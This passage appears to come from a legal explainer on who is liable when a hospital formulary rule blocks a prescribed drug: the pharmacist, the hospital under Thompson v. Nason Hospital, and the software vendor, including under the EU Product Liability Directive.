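**The pharmacist.** Courts have long accepted that pharmacists owe patients professional care, but many of the cases concern drugs they dispensed, not drugs they refused, so it is less certain how a court would judge this refusal. The Medi-Cal physician in *Wickline* decided by telephone from incomplete information, and the court did not call him negligent. A pharmacist has less excuse for deciding that way, since he can usually open the chart or visit the ward. If he refused without reading the physician's explanation, or recommended a plainly unsuitable drug, the patient would have a strong argument against him.

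**The hospital** is normally liable for its employees' negligence, so it would probably have to pay damages if the pharmacist was at fault. It can also be liable for its own rules. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held in *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991) that hospitals have a duty to adopt and enforce adequate rules to ensure quality care, and *Muse* imposed liability for a harmful policy. Whether either decision covers a formulary block is still debatable. The patient's lawyers would look for evidence that the hospital knew its process was failing, such as a log of urgent requests that had waited all weekend. Although measuring delays creates this evidence, a hospital that never measures them may find it harder to show that its process was reasonable.

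A patient has a stronger case against the software vendor if the software malfunctioned, perhaps by dropping the physician's explanation before it reached the pharmacist. If the software did what the committee asked, the vendor will point out that the hospital wrote the rule. American courts have not agreed on whether software is a "product", for which a maker can be liable without proof of carelessness. The answer could also differ between a program the vendor sold and a rule the hospital's staff built inside it.

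A European patient may soon have an easier claim against the vendor. The EU's Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects without proof of fault. Member states must apply it to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The patient would still have to show that the software was defective, which is difficult when it correctly enforced a bad rule.
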